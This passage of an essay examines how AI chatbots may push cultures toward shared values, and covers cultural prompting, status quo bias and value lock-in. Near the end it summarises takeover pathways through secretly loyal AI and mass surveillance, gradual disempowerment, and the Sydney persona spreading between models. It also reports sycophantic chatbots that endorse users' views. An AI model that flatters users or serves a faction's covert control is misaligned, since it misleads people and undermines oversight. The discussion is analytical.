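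The anthropologist Alberto Acerbi has a different reason for doubting that cultures will become uniform. He observes that during globalisation, some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, have fallen while new small-scale cultures have kept appearing, according to *AI与人* (刘, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a report in *Nature*. In this view, culture recovers from pressure towards uniformity partly because people keep inventing new ways to differ.

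Acerbi does not assume that AI leaves this process unchanged. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote, argues that intelligent machines change how culture varies, how it spreads and which parts of it people keep. New small cultures may also differ in kind from the diversity that is disappearing. Fans of an obscure type of electronic music in Lima and Warsaw have created something new, but they have made the two cities slightly more alike, and their subculture does not replace a language with its own stories, jokes and kinship terms.

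### What a chatbot does that television could not

Television viewers can ignore a programme or argue with the screen, but the programme can't respond to them. Language models adapt to what each person writes and give an impression of empathy. Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that the habits people form with these models then spread to their dealings with one another. A foreign film can only show a Pakistani father a daughter who has already left home to live alone. If he tells a chatbot that his own daughter's plan to do the same would shame the family, it can take his objection seriously and suggest a compromise.

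Adapting to the user can also reduce an AI's influence. The father may get more help in explaining his own position than reasons to change it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude supported the values users expressed far more often than it resisted them. So whether a chatbot is better or worse at spreading its values than television, which gave everyone the same programme, probably depends on how clear the user's own values are. A chatbot may have most influence on people who haven't yet made up their minds, including many teenagers.

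AI also writes on people's behalf, so it can influence culture without persuading anyone. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) reports a test in which people and six models corrected a note "to reflect proper grammar". The note contained Pittsburgh-area slang such as "yinz" ("you all"). People kept the slang 76% of the time. Three of the models kept it in 70% to 100% of their versions, Llama 3 in 6%, and Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 never did.

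These models are old, and the wide differences between them show that deleting dialect is avoidable. The same study also found that models don't always follow American conventions. When asked to put mixed dates into one format, 70% of the American participants wrote the month first, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 tended to write the day first.

Television had many producers, and a country could support its own. But a fairly small number of companies supply most of the world's chatbots, and having several suppliers does not guarantee variety. The Decoder reported on research led by Liwei Jiang in which 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times. Almost all the results were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver", so switching to another company's chatbot would probably have produced a similar metaphor.

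### Countries that build their own models

Governments and companies in many countries are building or adapting language models, partly to avoid depending on foreign ones. India has Sarvam's models, the United Arab Emirates has JAIS and Russia has YaLM. Tao and colleagues mention a Swedish version of GPT from the research centre AI Sweden, and a Japanese government project that began partly to address cultural and linguistic bias.

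In Europe, the emphasis in late 2026 is on control. On 6 October, the French company Mistral presented its largest model, Large 4, and promised to publish its weights, the learned numbers that let others run the model on their own computers. Mistral said this would let institutions and public administrations run AI under their own policies, according to AIthropology Lab's *स्वायत्तता, किसके लिए?* (2026). The Next Web reported later that month that Mistral had released the weights.

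*Memoria cultural vs. memoria de máquina* (AIthropology Lab, 2026) describes a conference in Dublin on 2 October at which Europe's libraries, archives and museums argued that their collections should be part of the infrastructure for a public AI. This could add text that the web lacks. But archives contain more of a society's past values than its present ones, so a model that learned heavily from them might fit the Ireland of 1950 better than today's Ireland.

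Countries that can't afford to train a large model from scratch can adapt an existing one, and many of the strongest models that anyone can download come from Chinese companies. In 2025, the government-backed programme AI Singapore based a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asia, on Alibaba's Qwen. Running a Chinese model in Singapore gives the operator control over privacy, price and further training, but it does not remove the values the model already expresses.

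So a model built in a country does not necessarily reflect that country's values. *Mirroring Cultural Dominance* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Qwen, YaLM and JAIS on 45 World Values Survey questions. The American model gave the most liberal answers, followed by the Chinese, Russian and Emirati ones. Yet the models' answers were closest to those of Americans. The study had only one model per country, so a difference between two companies could look like a difference between two cultures. But its result agrees with Haslett and colleagues' larger comparison of Chinese and American models.

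National models could therefore slow convergence less than we would expect from how many there are. If society A replaces a foreign AI that scores 7 with a national one that scores 6.5, while its own people score 2, the pull on them falls by only a tenth. To reduce the pull much further, a national project would have to change the model's values as well as who owns it. The cheapest way to start may be with the example answers that developers use in post-training. A few thousand answers by Tamil writers to questions about marriage, work and ageing parents would cost far less than a new model.

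People must also want to use a national model. One that is noticeably worse at homework or programming will lose users to ChatGPT, whatever its values. Brazil's military government helped the television network Globo grow, but Globo kept its audience by spending about 15 times as much per episode as its main Mexican rival.

### Telling a model where its user lives

A cheaper remedy is cultural prompting, or telling an existing model to answer as someone from a particular country. Tao and colleagues repeated their survey for 107 countries and territories, each time telling the models to answer as an average person born and living there. This brought the three newest models' answers closer to those of the real population in 71% to 81% of these places. The distances below are for GPT-4o and are measured on the cultural map.

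| Country or territory | No country named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Average of all 107 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

GPT-4o's default answers were already so close to Finland's that almost any change would have made them worse, but they became much worse. The model's portrayal of an average Finn was much less accurate than its portrayal of an average Jordanian, even though Finland probably has far more text online per person. Naming a country may produce an exaggerated picture of it, like the outdated image of Japan in the ten-country study.

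A good score on the map doesn't rule out stereotyping either. A model could match Jordan's averages on ten questions and still bring up religion and family honour when a Jordanian wants help choosing a university course. A good score also doesn't show that the instruction would keep working throughout a real conversation. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which models drifted noticeably from an assigned character within about eight exchanges. A user who asked for Jordanian advice might therefore get advice closer to Finnish values later in a long conversation.

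Even when cultural prompting by nationality matches a country's average perfectly, it creates a further problem by making people within that country more alike. Suppose the average person in a country scores 3 on self-expression and one woman there scores 7. A Western-leaning chatbot that also scores 7 suits her well, while one set to her country's average would pull her towards the views of relatives and neighbours she disagrees with. If every chatbot moved its users a tenth of the way to their national average, the differences between countries would stay the same, but the differences between people within each country would shrink by a tenth.

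Letting people describe themselves would avoid this, as would a chatbot that learned each user's values over time. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model of writing style, personalised AI preserves more variety. But people are poor judges of when a chatbot is flattering them. Ghosh and colleagues cite a study in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' views almost 50% more than other people did, and users trusted them more. A chatbot that mirrors each user's views keeps people different partly by making it harder for them to change their minds.

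Other researchers try to build variety into the model itself. In pluralistic training, developers aim for a model that can represent several reasonable views instead of a single preferred one. DARLING, a 2025 method described in 刘's article, rewards a model for answers that are both good and different from one another. This addresses repetition more directly than cultural skew. Ten different answers about an ageing parent could all assume that the adult child alone should decide, so a developer would also need to check whose views the answers represent.

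Ghosh and colleagues propose that chatbots show replies from several characters side by side. One character might stress duty to parents and another might stress independence. Users would then see the disagreement and have to settle it themselves. The proposal is untested as a way to protect cultural diversity, and some people who want a quick answer would probably read only the first reply. Most research on pluralistic AI has the same gap, because it relies on automatic scores or expert ratings rather than on what happens to users.

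### Avoiding the sound of AI

People can also resist by refusing to sound like a machine. 刘 argues that the wish to be distinctive makes culture resilient, and that this wish grows stronger when people worry that readers will mistake their words for AI output. 刘 says a growing number of people now avoid words and sentence patterns they associate with AI.

This reaction depends on recognising the style. A fluent English speaker may notice "delve", but someone writing in a third language often can't tell which phrases sound artificial. The people whose writing the AI changes most may therefore be the least able to resist it. Developers can also train the most recognisable habits out of their models, which leaves people less to notice and avoid.

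Values are harder to notice than words. Few people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment noticed a slant when they agreed with it. In the American university applicants' essays, wording became more varied while ideas became less so. Someone editing a letter to her sister might delete every phrase that sounds like ChatGPT but keep its advice to put herself first.

People who see a chatbot as American, godless or bourgeois may react more strongly and reject its views along with its vocabulary. Jackson and Medvedev note that Western organisations have faced accusations of spreading immorality and imperialism in several countries. AI companies could face the same accusations, and contact with a skewed AI might then push some people further from its values. None of the experiments on AI and values has tested this in a society where many people distrust the West.

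### When governments set the values

A government that distrusts foreign AI can promote its own, which could preserve cultural differences in a way many of its citizens would not choose. A state chatbot that keeps teaching the official values, whatever people come to think, would act like the fixed local norms in the earlier illustration. It would keep the country distinct by making it harder for its people to change.

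Separate systems could also make societies more different. Suppose again that societies A and B score 2 and 8, and that local norms follow what people think. Each government supplies an AI slightly more extreme than its population, scoring 1 in A and 9 in B. If people move 1% of the way towards their AI each year, the gap grows from 6 to 7 in about 69 years and eventually approaches 8. Survey results might then suggest that both countries have strong and distinctive cultures, though neither population had asked for the change.

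Governments may try to impose national values on AI systems by law, but China shows how hard this is. Its 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", yet Chinese models still lean towards American answers on questions such as casual sex. It is apparently easier to control a model's answers about political leaders than its assumptions about family life, perhaps because officials check the political answers more closely and because models learn so much from text and examples that no government chose.

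A single AI system can treat users differently depending on the language they use. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, which declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but answered them in English. It also gave more false information about the Russian government in Russian and Ukrainian than in English. Two neighbours in Riga who used Bard in different languages could have received different accounts of the same war.

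Brazil's experience suggests that even a government-backed broadcaster can spread values the government did not intend. The military government supported Globo to unify the country and control political information, and it was far more interested in settling remote areas than in family planning. But several of Globo's writers opposed the regime. They filled their serials with working women, adultery and criticism of religious tradition, and La Ferrara and colleagues found that births fell in areas that received Globo's signal. A government that supervises a chatbot has fewer writers to worry about, and it can change the chatbot's instructions overnight without users seeing the new version.

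## Would it be bad if cultures grew more alike?

Cultures growing more alike would be good in some cases and bad in others, depending on what disappears, what replaces it and how the change happens. The end of legal slavery made societies more alike, and hardly anyone wants that difference back. But if families stopped caring for old people at home because chatbots kept suggesting something else, many people would see that as a loss.

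An invented case helps to test the arguments. Kavitha is 24 and lives with her parents in Madurai, in southern India. She and her mother look after her father, who has Parkinson's disease. A company in Bengaluru, several hours away, offers her a job at twice her salary. Over the next year she asks an AI assistant dozens of questions, such as how to answer her mother's worries and whether it is selfish to want to go. The answers are kind and sensible, but each gives her career slightly more weight than most people around her would. Her own priorities shift the same way. Experiments have shown only a short-lived shift of this kind, but suppose that Kavitha's lasts and she takes the job.

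### Trying out different ways of living

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that because people are fallible and most of their truths are only half-truths, they need "experiments of living" to find out which ways of life work. He also argued that people notice faults in their own way of life when they see others living differently. Mill credited Europe's progress to the differences among its nations and classes, and worried that education, trade and better communications were exposing everyone to the same influences.

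Mill also thought people develop their judgement only by making choices. Someone who follows a custom just because it is the custom gets no practice in deciding what is best. Mill would therefore have defended Kavitha's freedom to leave against her neighbours' disapproval. But if she leaves because an assistant keeps nudging her, she uses her judgement no more than if she stayed because daughters always do. If millions of young adults get the same nudge, fewer families will live the other way, and people will also have fewer chances to learn from them.

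Mill limited the argument to choices that mainly concern the person making them, and made an exception where affection or other people's rights are involved. Kavitha's choice involves affection and possibly rights. Cultures disagree about whether a sick father has a right to his daughter's care, so Mill's principle can't settle her case.

### Do varied groups solve problems better?

A more practical argument is that different people find different solutions. In *Making the Difference*, Page (2007) argues that a varied team can beat a team of the best individuals, because the best individuals tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. He adds that people's values and cultures shape how they see a problem.

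Grim, Singer and colleagues reran the simulation behind this claim in *Wisdom of Crowds, Wisdom of the Few*. They arranged 2,000 possible answers in a loop and gave each a random score from 1 to 100. Each simulated person had a set of three numbers, such as 12, 4 and 5, and moved along the loop by one of those numbers whenever this led to a higher score. Team members took turns, each starting where the last one had got stuck, until nobody could improve the answer. Teams of nine randomly chosen members averaged 94.82, while teams of the nine best individuals averaged 92.53.

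The result depends on the kind of problem. The best individuals won when answers close together on the loop had similar scores, a setup that Grim and colleagues consider more realistic. Random teams won again when the researchers allowed a wider range of methods.

Page also relies on a mathematical theorem, but Thompson shows in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. It assumes that no individual always finds the best answer and that everyone working together always does. When Thompson reran the simulation, teams chosen to be as different as possible did worse than the typical random team, so more difference does not always help.

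A second result of Page's concerns predictions:

group's error = average individual error − spread of the predictions

Page gives the example of seven experts who predicted the order in which American football teams would pick new players. Measured in squared differences, their average error was 137.3 and the spread of their predictions was 102.9, so the error of their combined prediction was 34.4. The best single expert's error was 75.

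The equation always holds, but adding variety doesn't always help. If the true answer is 10, guesses of 8 and 12 average exactly 10. A third guess of 40 greatly increases the spread but moves the average to 20.

The Hong-Page theorem is hard to apply to cultures mainly because it assumes that everyone scores the answers in the same way, as *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) spells out. If Kavitha's relatives all want her father to have good care, a wider range of ideas could help them find a plan, such as a rota of cousins or a job she can do partly from home. But if they disagree about whether her career or her father should come first, they are scoring the answers differently, and the theorem doesn't apply.

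Variety can also exist within groups or between them. *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) simulated people who differed in what they knew. Groups whose members knew similar things did best in the long run, because the groups stayed different from each other. If cultures work similarly, mixing everyone evenly would eventually remove the variety that made mixing useful.

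### Traditions that might turn out to be right

Nobody knows for certain how much adult children owe their parents. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning doubt about what is right even when the facts are clear. Such doubt is a reason to be cautious about abandoning old customs. Mill thought a custom was some evidence of what people had learned from experience, though their experience might have been too narrow or the lesson might not suit a particular person.

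Suppose people are 80% sure that their society would be better off without some custom. If they let it die out and are wrong, the mistake costs 100 units, because nobody remembers how to live that way. If some families keep it up and it turns out to be worthless, that costs 10. The expected costs are:

- letting it die out: 0.2 × 100 = 20
- keeping it in some families: 0.8 × 10 = 8

So it can be worth keeping a custom that is probably wrong. But if the harm from keeping it is 30 instead of 10, the second figure rises to 24 and the custom is no longer worth keeping.

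The same reasoning does not support slavery, because the chance that slavery was right is close to zero and the harm to enslaved people is enormous. People can also keep a record of a practice without making anyone live under it, although a written description of a way of caring for parents may preserve much less of it than a family that still cares for them that way.

The calculation has two weaknesses. It measures both kinds of mistake on a single scale, which people with different moral views may not accept. It also leaves out who bears the loss. If Kavitha stays at home so that humanity keeps its options open, she gives up half the salary she could earn for a benefit that goes mostly to strangers.

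Moral uncertainty is also a reason to expose people to other cultures. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* argues that people can fully evaluate their own values only by comparing them with those of other cultures. An assistant that always agreed with Kavitha's neighbours would deprive her of that comparison. If she is unsure, she could look for a reversible choice, such as a six-month trial in Bengaluru. But even the trial isn't fully reversible, because she can't get back six months of her father's remaining good health.

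### A community's claim to its own way of life

The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture to be free. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010), he sees cultures as "contexts of choice", which give people options that make sense to them. In Madurai, Kavitha can stay with her parents and expect people to respect her for it. If most of her generation leaves, she will still be allowed to stay, but people may begin to see staying as a failure. In this way, many free individual choices can take an option away from people who come later.

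Kymlicka also argues that people don't choose which culture they are born into, so a fair society should help those whose culture is at a disadvantage. Banning discrimination isn't enough, because a state can't be culturally neutral. It has to run its schools in some language and choose some public holidays. An AI assistant has a similar problem, because it has to decide how much weight to give Kavitha's career relative to her parents, and weighing them equally is also taking a position.

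Jeremy Waldron's *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992) is the best-known reply. Waldron accepts that people need meaningful options but denies that these have to come from a single culture. Many people already draw on several cultures, and communities "do not come ready-packaged". Kavitha might work in Bengaluru, pay for a nurse, and go home for every festival. Her way of life would differ from both her grandmother's and a Canadian's, and Waldron would see nothing lost or second-rate in that.

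In *Belonging in the cosmopolitan imaginary*, Calhoun objects that cosmopolitan thinkers give too little weight to belonging and solidarity. A life that mixes cultures is easier for someone with money and skills that employers want. Kavitha's father depends on people who feel bound to him in particular, and he can't replace them by choosing from a wider range of cultures.

It is also unclear who can make a claim on a culture's behalf. *Cultural Dissent* criticises laws that protect a culture by letting the group exclude its own dissenters. Kavitha belongs to her culture as much as her father does, and her wish to leave may be part of how it is changing. Protecting the culture from outside influence could therefore mean siding with the older generation against the younger.

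### When growing alike is an improvement

People who move between countries benefit when those countries recognise the same rights. If every country lets a woman keep her own wages and travel without her father's permission, she can rely on those rights wherever she works.

Shared standards also make cooperation easier. Sourati and colleagues, who mostly warn against uniformity, accept that too much diversity makes it harder for people to communicate and coordinate, and that promoting a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak a dialect. But much cooperation needs only shared rules. An engineer in Bengaluru and one in Toronto can agree on a deadline while disagreeing about what they owe their parents. Easier cooperation is therefore a much stronger reason for convergence in language, law and technical standards than in family values.

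The abolition of slavery is the clearest example of a good convergence. Slavery was legal in many societies for most of recorded history. The last country to abolish it, Mauritania, did so in 1981, though forced labour continues in many places. Societies would have become just as similar if they had all adopted slavery, so this convergence was good because they gave up a terrible practice, not because they grew more alike.

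In the earlier example of two societies, an AI system that scores 7 moves society A from 2 to 2.5 and society B from 8 to 7.9. If the best possible score is 8, the societies' combined distance from it falls from 6 to 5.6. If the best possible score is 2, that distance rises from 6 to 6.4. The gap between the societies narrows by the same amount either way, so measuring convergence can't show whether values have improved.

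People need a standard for "better" to call a change an improvement, and cultures disagree about that standard too. One candidate is freedom from domination, meaning that nobody has arbitrary power over anyone else. On this view, even the slave of a kind master is unfree, because the master could interfere at any time (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The philosopher Frank Lovett argues that states should move as quickly as possible to end practices that directly involve domination, even if the people involved value them.

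Slavery is clearly wrong by this standard, and Kavitha would have good reason to leave if her father kept her wages and locked away her papers. The standard doesn't settle what she should do if she is free to go and he simply needs her. Some people would also deny that a parent's authority over an unmarried daughter is arbitrary, since custom gives the parent duties as well as powers.

People have often been confident, and badly wrong, about what would make a culture better. Mill wrote that most of the world had, "properly speaking, no history", because custom ruled it completely, and that only foreigners could improve China further. He also defended despotism over people he called barbarians, if it improved them. In *Globalisation, Multiculturalism, and Law*, Ghai describes how colonial powers used claims of cultural superiority to justify a mission to civilise others. In *Cosmopolitanism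 Inside Out*, Stefancic and Delgado (2014) warn that harm can still follow when the ideals of rich countries become the basis for everyone's rights.

This history gives us good reason to distrust anyone who is sure that their own culture's values should spread. It doesn't show that all values are equally good, since critics who condemn colonialism are applying a standard themselves. We can probably be most confident in judging a practice when the people living under it would agree with us if they could speak freely. We can therefore be more confident in condemning slavery, which enslaved people overwhelmingly wanted to be free of, than in judging Kavitha's situation, because daughters in her position want many different things.

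### Does it matter how people change?

Even a good change can come about in a bad way. Slavery ended partly through argument and partly through war and foreign pressure. Mill thought agreement was desirable only if it came from the fullest and freest comparison of opposing opinions, and noted that people who want improvement may try to force it on others. Force can also backfire. Cécile Laborde argues that France's ban on headscarves in state schools encourages some parents to move their daughters to religious schools, where the girls meet a narrower range of views.

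Kavitha's assistant doesn't force her to do anything, but it doesn't compare her options fairly. If it had set out the cases for staying and for going, and she had found the case for going more convincing, few people could object to its part in her decision. Instead, dozens of its answers emphasized one side slightly more than the other, and no single answer gave her a reason to question the emphasis.

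One reply is that most values form through influences people don't notice. Parents praise some behaviour and frown at other behaviour long before a child can argue. Schools reward individual marks, and advertisers link success with certain cars and flats. Mill described people so used to conforming that it never occurred to them to want anything but what was customary. Kavitha didn't notice the influences behind her sense of duty either. If unnoticed influence always made a value illegitimate, her loyalty to her parents would be as suspect as her new ambition.

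So we can't judge the influence by whether she noticed it at the time or whether she later approved of the move. After two years in Bengaluru, she may judge the move by priorities she acquired there. If she had stayed, she might have been just as sure that staying was right.

A better test is whether Kavitha can later find out about the influence, compare it with alternatives, and reject it without giving up too much. Many families pass this test. Kavitha's does, because she knows what her parents believe, has seen other households, and can argue with her mother. A family that banned books and visitors would fail. Some traditional upbringings can therefore fail the test, as can some uses of AI.

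Today's AI assistants do fairly badly on this test. Users can't detect a cultural bias from any single answer, the developer may not have measured it, and a rival company's assistant may share it. Warning people about the bias may not be enough either, since warnings did not protect participants in the experiments with biased writing suggestions.

The company behind an assistant also has more power than a parent. Kavitha's parents influence one or two children and have to live with the results. A company can change the advice that hundreds of millions of people get, without asking them or sharing the consequences. This resembles the kind master's power, although "domination" is too strong a word while users can easily close the app and ask someone else.

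*Cultural Negotiations* makes a related criticism of the political theorist Seyla Benhabib, who sees cultures as constantly changing through dialogue. It argues that she fails to distinguish changes people make autonomously from other changes, and that she overlooks how unequal power can prevent real dialogue. If Kavitha argues with her assistant, she may change its answer in that conversation, but she can't change how it answers other people in Madurai.

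The difference between examined reasons and unnoticed defaults is therefore real, but it is one of degree. An assistant could help Kavitha rely more on examined reasons by telling her that people disagree about what she owes her parents, giving the strongest reasons on each side, and asking which matter to her. Even this would not be neutral, because asking what matters to her assumes that the decision is hers alone. In some families, the first question would be what her parents think.

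## Could the values of the present become fixed for good?

Culturally skewed chatbots could slow changes in values, but they almost certainly couldn't stop them for good by themselves. For that to happen, someone would also have to keep the same values in AI systems for generations and leave people no way to switch systems or overrule them. Writers who take this kind of lock-in seriously mostly have far more powerful AI in mind, such as AI that runs ministries and armies. The evidence about today's chatbots bears on the smaller question of whether they hold changing societies back.

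### Do models keep up with changing societies?

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well four models reproduce the recent history of national values. They chose 40 countries that the World Values Survey had covered at least three times between about 1999 and 2023. For each of the ten questions behind the cultural map, they asked the models what share of people would give each answer. Their prompts named no country, only a country, or both a country and a survey year. They then plotted the models' estimates and the survey results on the same map, where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. These units differ from those in the studies described earlier.

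| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average lag in years | Share of movement captured | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.15 | 4.5 | 56% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 | 7.0 | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 6.0 | 58% | 2 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.24 | 4.7 | 68% | 0 |

The distances and lags are for questions that named only the country. When the questions named no country, the models were 0.49 to 0.62 units away, so naming one removed most of the error. Accuracy varied more between countries than between models, with the average error ranging from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five worst, although there is plenty of text online in their languages.

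To estimate the lag, the researchers matched each model's answer for a country to the survey from that country it most resembled. Brazil's surveys took place in 2006, 2014 and 2018, so a model whose answer for Brazil was closest to the 2014 results would be four years behind. They left out four countries that had barely changed.

This method probably exaggerates the lag. A model can only be matched to the latest survey or an earlier one, so an error in its answers can make it look out of date but never ahead of its time. A model matched to one of each country's surveys at random would be about 1.2 surveys behind on average, and the four models were 0.67 to 0.97 behind. The direction of the errors also only partly fits a lag. Most of the countries were moving towards self-expression, so a model with an outdated picture should place them too close to survival values. Three of the models instead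 placed them too far towards self-expression, which looks more like the usual cultural skew. On the other axis, the three American models placed countries slightly too close to the traditional end, as expected from a lag.

The evidence on movement is stronger. Ten countries, including Germany, Turkey and Brazil, had moved in a clear direction, but the models showed only 45% to 68% of that movement. If one of these countries had moved 0.30 units, Claude would typically have shown it moving about 0.14. For the four most stable countries, all four models showed more movement than the surveys did.

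A model could get the general direction right by portraying every society as modernising. Daryani and colleagues tested for this by comparing each change in a model's version of a country with the actual change there in the same years, and then with changes there in different years. If the model captures when a country changed, the same-year match should be closer. It was clearly closer only for Gemini and, by a narrow margin, Claude. Among the 14 countries with four surveys, GPT-5.5 also passed, but Qwen never did.

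The models did worst on Indonesia, India, Jordan, Japan, South Korea and Zimbabwe, where values moved one way and then turned back sharply. The researchers counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its results turned sharply at the right time and covered at least half of the real distance. Only four of the 24 attempts succeeded. Claude's results for Zimbabwe, for example, turned at the right time but covered only 19% of the distance.

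These results concern how models describe countries when asked, which may differ from the values in their everyday advice. For example, a Jordanian who asks whether to accept a job abroad isn't asking for an estimate of Jordanian opinion in 2018. But adding the year of the latest survey to the question made almost no difference, which suggests that telling a model where and when its user lives may not keep it up to date.

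### Advice that favours what already exists

Chatbots could also hold societies back by favouring whatever is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović tested for this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). They wrote pairs of policy dilemmas that differed only in which option was already in force. In one pair, an adviser asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. A chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already the policy, according to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026).

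In 28,800 answers, six chatbots recommended going ahead with existing plans about 70% of the time and with new ones about 34% of the time. Only 6.2% of the variation in answers came from which chatbot the researchers asked, so switching to another company's model would have made little difference. ScholarPeer reports no clear sign of this bias toward existing plans in advice about recipes or home heating.

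Part of this preference may be reasonable. An existing policy has usually survived some debate, and repealing it takes effort. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It found that several status quo effects were small when models knew that the "existing" label was random and that switching itself had no downside, though it couldn't rule out a bias. People also tend to prefer inaction, but language models endorsed it more often than people did in the moral dilemmas described in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

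Chatbots' advice can also lag behind what people already do. According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway than to users in Canada, but in both countries they did so less often than people were already buying them.

A preference for existing policies would affect societies differently from a cultural skew. If people in a country with strict divorce laws and people in one with liberal divorce laws asked a chatbot whether to change them, a culturally skewed chatbot would push both countries towards the same law, while one that favours the status quo would tell each to keep its own. A preference for the status quo could therefore entrench present values while preserving the differences between countries. The experiments mostly concern climate and public policy, so nobody knows how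 strong this preference is when someone asks about leaving a marriage or a religion.

### Why a lag is not lock-in

An AI system that is always a few years behind slows change down but still follows it. Suppose that people in some country would move 0.1 points a year on a value without AI. Suppose also that AI pulls them a small fraction of the way towards its own answers each year, and that those answers always match the country's values from some years earlier. Once this settles into a steady pace:

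speed with AI = speed without AI ÷ (1 + yearly pull × lag in years)

With a pull of 1% and a lag of six years, people move about 0.094 points a year, and a change that would have taken 50 years takes 53. With a lag of 20 years, the same change takes 60 years. The 1% rate, also used in the earlier illustrations, is made up and fairly strong.

Even a model that never changed would be unlikely to stop a determined movement. The model's pull grows as people move away from it, but at 1% of the distance a year, it would balance a push for change of 0.1 points a year only when people were 10 points away (0.01 × 10 = 0.1), which is the full width of a scale from 0 to 10. To stop them within two points, the pull would have to be 5% a year.

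AI models change because developers keep replacing them. A lag would start to resemble lock-in only if it grew by about a year every year, which could happen if each new model learned almost entirely from text that earlier models wrote. In the Bayesian feedback model described earlier, beliefs can also become permanently stuck on a wrong answer, but with many users this probably requires people to trust AI more than themselves.

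### What deliberate lock-in would take

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the best-known case for worrying about lock-in. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he compares history to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which hardens as it cools.

One of his historical examples is ancient China, where many schools of thought once competed. The Qin dynasty, which united the country in 221 BCE, imposed a harsh philosophy called Legalism and persecuted its rivals, but the dynasty fell after about 15 years. The Han dynasty later adopted Confucianism, which remained highly influential for about two thousand years. A ruler's determination to fix a society's values therefore doesn't guarantee that they will last, but values that become part of a country's schools and civil service can last a very long time, even without AI.

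MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make values last much longer, because software can be copied exactly and doesn't age. He also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. If a world power had been able to fix its values permanently in 1700, slavery might never have ended. People today probably have moral blind spots too, so fixing present values would be dangerous even if they were better than any before.

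Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values and pursue them for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They use "AGI" to mean AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can.

Their argument starts with data storage. Institutions usually lose their founders' intentions over time, but computers can preserve information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and repairing any that differ from the majority. Suppose each copy of an instruction has an independent 1% chance of being corrupted each year, and the institution repairs the copies annually. The chance that most copies fail in the same year is about 1 in 100,000 with five copies and about 1 in 2.3 billion with 11.

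People reinterpret old words, so even perfect copies of a constitution would not fix its meaning for good. American judges can't ask the framers of the US Constitution how it applies to the internet. But an institution that stored whole AI minds could restart the originals centuries later and ask what they had meant. AI systems with well-understood goals could then carry out the instructions and check each other for signs of change. The institution wouldn't need to hire and train a new generation of officials every few decades.

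The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could if the world's leading economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. They say this is possible but don't say it is likely. Their argument also depends on developers learning to give AI systems goals that reliably stay the same.

Today's culturally skewed chatbots meet almost none of these conditions. Developers often don't know what values their chatbots express in a given language, and nobody is trying to preserve those values. People can close the app, ask a relative, or use another model. A skew that arises by accident from web text and example answers is therefore unlikely to last forever, unless someone later gives the systems that have it a great deal of power.

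*Here Are The Pathways*, a forum post, lists several ways that a small group could use AI to gain that much power. The group could build AI systems that are secretly or openly loyal to its members, or use AI for surveillance on a much larger scale. The post also warns about AI that reliably follows bad values. None of these routes requires a cultural skew. Someone planning a coup would care far more about whether the military's AI follows their orders than about its cultural values, such as its views on caring for elderly parents.

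### When culture no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even without a dictator or a plan, people could permanently lose their influence over society through many small and individually sensible decisions to let AI do things instead.

This account of culture borrows from biology, treating ideas, customs and values as variants that compete to spread. Until now, every variant has needed human hosts. Some, such as a good recipe or a way to settle disputes, help their hosts. Others spread like parasites by exploiting people's weaknesses. But a belief that badly damaged the communities that held it tended to disappear when those communities lost out to others. This dependence on people limited how harmful a culture could become, though not enough to prevent slavery and genocide.

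Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this limit because it is the first technology that could gradually replace people in every part of culture. AI systems already write, recommend and summarise stories. If they came to do most of this for each other, ideas could succeed because AI systems handle them easily, whether or not those ideas did people any good.

"Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, is an early example of a pattern passing from one company's AI to another's. Users posted their conversations with it online and journalists wrote about it, so later models learned from those accounts. A few lines of instructions could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. But the pattern spread because people found it fascinating, and developers now train their products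 to avoid it, so it is weak evidence that culture could soon continue without people.

Human culture as a whole could lose most of its influence over where society goes and still flourish. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who can now make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

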